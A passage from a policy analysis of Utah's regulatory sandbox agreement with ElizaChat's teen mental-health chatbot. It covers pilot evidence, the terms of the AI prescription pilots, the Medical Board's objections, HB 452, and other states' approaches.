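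The pilot may not produce the evidence that Boyd described either. Reports on guardrails can show whether the chatbot stays within its limits and alerts adults when it should. To find out whether it helps students, researchers would need to compare those who were offered it with a similar group who were not, measuring distress, use of professional care and any harm over several months. According to the state's summary, ElizaChat must report on "outcomes", but neither the state nor the company has described such a comparison.

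## Whether a sandbox suits a mental-health chatbot for teenagers

The case for testing ElizaChat's chatbot under a relaxed rule has five premises:

1. Too few professionals are available for the teenagers who need help.
2. Many teenagers already confide in general chatbots, so refusing a trial does not keep them away from AI.
3. Licensing rules that predate the technology keep useful products off the market.
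4. A supervised trial produces evidence about whether a product is safe and helpful.
5. Legislators use that evidence to write better law.

The last two matter most because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence. Critics have mostly written about Utah's later prescription pilots or therapy chatbots in general, so their points apply to ElizaChat only where the circumstances are similar.

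### Scarce care and general chatbots

Most Utah counties have too few mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026), which compares four states' laws, notes that about 40% of adolescents nationwide who need mental health care receive no treatment.

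ElizaChat's chatbot is not allowed to treat anyone. If it works as intended, it will find more students who need a therapist and send them to the same overstretched professionals. It could still ease the shortage of therapists by helping students early enough that fewer need treatment. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence that the chatbot does this.

The premise about general chatbots is stronger. Aldhalimi cites a survey of 1,058 adolescents and young adults in which 13% had used generative AI for mental health advice. Of those, 93% said the advice was helpful, though this doesn't show whether they got better.

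Some evidence of what people do when they lose a specialised chatbot comes from Ash, a wellbeing app for adults that its makers withdrew from the UK in January 2026. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* (Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues, 2026) reports where former users had mainly gone for support. About 27% named general AI tools, 26% had sought no support, 8% named a private therapist and 5% named the National Health Service. Only 5.3% of the people invited responded, and most of the paper's authors worked for the company that makes Ash. The survey also covers only adults who had lost an app, so it does not show that teenagers would give up ChatGPT if their school offered something safer. The 10 sign-ups among 200 students in Highland Park suggest that many might not.

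Testing on minors is the hardest part of the agreement to defend. A school that offers students an app gives it an endorsement that ChatGPT doesn't have when a teenager chooses to open it at home. Utah has been more cautious about minors with Nolla Health's AI, which may treat mild acne but must block anyone under 18 or refer them to a person, even though acne is common among teenagers. Some of the difference is explained by the fact that Nolla's AI can prescribe medicine and ElizaChat's cannot, but failing to recognize that a student is suicidal is far more harmful than choosing the wrong acne cream.

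University researchers normally need an ethics board's approval before trying a product on distressed minors. The public descriptions of the ElizaChat pilot mention parental consent but not an ethics board. The office answers this concern with its phased rollout. Boyd also defended experiments more generally in Pluribus News' *Legislators move to rein in AI therapy*, arguing that they let good practice develop "instead of trying to push it away".

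### A regulator that also promotes the industry

State of Utah's *Generative AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides the office presented in October 2024, called it "totally unclear" how the law applied to AI doing work like a clinician's. The slides also noted "numerous obstacles" to licensing software directly and warned that a ban could itself harm consumers. There is some evidence that regulation drives products away. According to *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, the company behind one of the first mental-health chatbots announced in summer 2025 that it would stop supporting its main product, partly because of regulatory challenges. But that was the company's own explanation, and Utah can relax only state rules, so a company with a federal problem would gain little from a Utah agreement.

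The office has to protect the public and foster innovation, and these duties can conflict. When the office announced the ElizaChat deal, Boyd spoke of "allowing their service to flourish", as MultiState reports. Dave Barney, ElizaChat's chief executive, had said at the office's launch that working closely with the government gave the company a better opportunity "to shape policy", according to TechBuzz News (2024).

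The office replies that the Division of Professional Licensing must also sign. That is a real check, but not an independent one, because the division and the office both belong to the Department of Commerce.

The sandbox may also be unfair to competitors, because a company with an identical chatbot gets no cure period unless it negotiates its own agreement. The office reduces this problem by accepting applications from any company and publishing the agreements. But negotiating case by case takes time, and the office later asked the state's Medical Licensing Board to help it evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, according to the State of Utah's undated slides, *Healthcare AI*. A general law would treat competitors alike and spare the office some of that work.

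Parents may also take a state agreement as an endorsement. The office denies that it is one, but the state's publicity can give that impression. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the state's agreement with Doctronic in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The department later told the Medical Board that it does not promote any private company, but a parent who saw only the announcement could reasonably believe otherwise.

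### What a supervised trial can show

In its October 2024 slides, the office reviewed research on AI in mental health and found that only some tools were safe and effective. It concluded that the state should require evidence "comparable to other devices". The state announced the ElizaChat agreement less than seven weeks later. No such evidence for the chatbot is public, and neither are any results from the pilot.

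Utah's later agreements are much more specific. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and Legion Health's renews prescriptions for certain psychiatric medicines. The table compares the terms of the Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla agreements with the public descriptions of ElizaChat's terms.

| | ElizaChat | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
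| Human review at the start | Regular review of the system | A doctor approves every renewal | A doctor approves each of the first 250 | Two doctors approve every prescription |
| Threshold for lighter review | None public | 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, plus the office's consent | Over 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250, then over 99% on the next 1,000 | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases |
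| Reports to the state | "Regular" | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly and quarterly |
| Insurance or self-insurance | Not mentioned | Required | Required | Required |

A "hard stop" is a case that the AI must hand to a person. Legion's AI, for example, must hand over a case if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

These thresholds give the public something to check, but they are less demanding than they look. Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. Even if none of the 250 cases involved a dangerous mistake, the true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Agreement with doctors also does not show that patients are better off.

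The same arithmetic makes it harder to test whether a chatbot notices students in danger. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of them, the state would need to see it catch 29 out of 29. If 3% of students were at serious risk, as in the invented example of escalation, that would take a pilot with nearly 1,000 students. Someone would also have to assess every student independently to find out whom the chatbot had missed.

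A clinician cannot approve each reply before a student sees it without making the chatbot too slow to be useful. But the state could have had clinicians write several hundred test conversations, including some with indirect signs of danger, and set a pass mark before any student used the app. Clinicians could then have read the early transcripts within a day. The office may have arranged something similar privately, but the public terms do not include it.

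### The Medical Board's objections to the prescription pilots

The prescription pilots drew criticism despite their detailed terms. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because doses may need changing and new side effects or drug interactions may appear. It recommended suspending the program immediately. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the refillable medicines include blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding.

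The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Boyd and the head of the licensing division wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data with them. The response addressed the immediate danger well, but it addressed the complaint about consultation less well, because the board became involved only after the launch.

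The early data were fairly reassuring. According to the State of Utah slides, doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations about as often as they agreed with each other, and the system tended to be too cautious. The office also disclosed on its Doctronic page that outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though it judged that the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

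The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss pilot proposals. Outside clinicians also review clinical proposals, and the office says third-party evaluators will vet new ones. None of these objections concerned ElizaChat, but the complaint about consultation could apply to its agreement too. Public descriptions of the agreement name the licensing division as an overseer and do not mention any board of therapists.

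### HB 452 and what the pilot could have taught

HB 452, Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots, is the best available test of whether the ElizaChat agreement led to better law. As enacted, it applies to chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. It covers such a chatbot only if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition.

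The law requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI and bars suppliers from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information and messages, with a few exceptions. Suppliers must label advertisements within conversations and may not use what a person types to choose or tailor the ads. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. Breaking an order issued under the law can cost up to $5,000 more.

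The law also gives suppliers a defence if the licensing division accuses them of unlicensed practice. A supplier must file a written safety policy with that division, keep records of how it built the chatbot, and prove that it was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. The policy has to describe, among other things:

- how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the chatbot;
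- how the supplier tests, before launch and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed person;
- how it responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
- how it puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

Suppliers need a policy that meets these requirements only if they want the defence, so Aldhalimi calls the law's clinical safety measures essentially voluntary. She adds that the law does not define meaningful involvement by clinicians, so a company can meet that requirement with very little of it. The law also does not require the division to approve a policy.

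Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* says that the agreement and the discussions with stakeholders "helped shape" HB 452. The pilot itself is unlikely to have taught legislators much, given the dates. Fierce Healthcare reported in July 2024 that a draft bill would probably circulate by the end of the year. By 16 October, the office had already proposed limits on selling data and on advertising, clear disclosure, and a "safe harbor" from unlicensed-practice laws for companies that followed good practice. The state announced the agreement on 2 December, and the bill appeared on 7 February 2025, less than ten weeks later.

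By then ElizaChat could have shown the state some early test conversations and the most obvious failures of its guardrails, but not whether students benefited over a school year. The office could have learned more from the negotiations, which began in 2024, well before the deal. They would have shown what worried a company about the licensing rule, which safeguards it would accept, and how much leniency the licensing division could tolerate. If the agreement did shape the law, it most likely did so through these negotiations.

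The bill's original text also suggests a link to the earlier work. It presumed that a supplier with a suitable safety policy had not been negligent, which matched the October proposal to protect companies from some negligence claims. Legislators dropped that presumption and replaced a similar one about licensing violations with the present defence, which the supplier has to prove. They also removed an exception for sharing data with researchers that might have made chatbots like ElizaChat's easier to study.

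A chatbot that alerts an adult has to reveal something about the student, but no exception to the law's ban on sharing information mentions parents, police or emergencies. This gap is hard to explain if lessons about escalation shaped the final text. The exceptions cover health care providers, health plans and contractors that help the chatbot function, and a school that has bought the app might count as a contractor. A court would probably allow an urgent warning anyway, since under the law, a good safety policy should deal with acute danger. The law also sets no special duties for chatbots that serve minors.

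In the abstract of their commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boyd and the psychiatrist Nina de Lacy write that the findings of Utah's wider regulatory review "informed legislation and best-practice guidance". Huntsman Mental Health Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI* describes the views gathered for the review. Clinicians stressed harm and professional risk, while people who had lived with mental illness often stressed access and empowerment. Academics worried about bias and long-term effects. Boyd said the office had also spoken with people in care facilities and the parents of affected children, who seldom have a voice in such debates. The institute's account does not mention ElizaChat.

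Boyd runs the office and de Lacy sits on its healthcare advisory group, so both have a stake in this story. Even so, their account fits the dates better than one in which the pilot produced the law. HB 452 is good evidence that consultation can improve a bill, and perhaps that negotiating with a company can, but it is almost no evidence that trying the product on students improved this one.

### Does ElizaChat still need special relief?

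HB 452 removes much of the original reason for the agreement. Since 7 May 2025, any supplier of a mental-health chatbot has been able to file a safety policy to support a defence against liability for unlicensed practice. Unlike the agreement, the defence has no 12-month limit. A successful defence removes that liability, whereas the agreement's cure period only gives the company time to correct a violation.

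The agreement could still help in two situations. If ElizaChat's policy promised that the chatbot would never diagnose anyone, and the chatbot then told a student that he had depression, the company would have broken its own policy and might lose the defence when it needed it. A policy that promised only careful testing and prompt correction would be safer for the company but less reassuring for parents. The cure period covers such a lapse under either policy.

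The other situation arises from how the company describes its product. To use the defence, ElizaChat would have to show that its chatbot meets the law's definition, that is, that people would expect it to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. This would be awkward to argue because the company sells the chatbot as a coach. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's filing page, *Mental Health Chatbot*, gives a broader definition that includes a chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can "otherwise improve" a user's mental health. ElizaChat would easily meet that definition, but the statute takes precedence over the web page.

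These are fairly narrow reasons to keep a special deal. If the state wants to continue studying ElizaChat, it could extend the deal on the condition that the company files a policy and publishes its results.

### Illinois and other alternatives

Illinois took a stricter approach in August 2025. According to Aldhalimi, its law restricts licensed clinicians' use of AI in diagnosis, treatment planning and therapeutic communication, but allows some administrative uses. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the bill, warning members that "the integrity of our profession will be at risk" if AI therapy spread. The warning partly reflects concern about jobs and status, but professional standards also protect patients.

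The Illinois approach avoids using teenagers to find out whether an AI therapist is safe, but it may keep good tools from patients along with bad ones. The law makes no exception for tools approved by the Food and Drug Administration. Patients can still use a general chatbot that the law does not cover, and the Ash survey gives some reason to expect that they will. Utah's approach leaves more room for a useful product, but a weak one can reach vulnerable people before anyone has shown that it works. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, which opposes a complete ban, called Utah's law "a positive step in the right direction" in Pluribus News.

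Other states have chosen approaches between these two. Nevada prohibits AI from performing the functions of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker, which could affect a product like ElizaChat's more directly than the Illinois law does. New York allows AI companions but requires their operators to have safety protocols, including referring users to appropriate care when the system detects suicidal thoughts. Utah could set a similar requirement for every chatbot that schools offer students, without waiting for another pilot, and use its sandbox to test how well different systems meet it.
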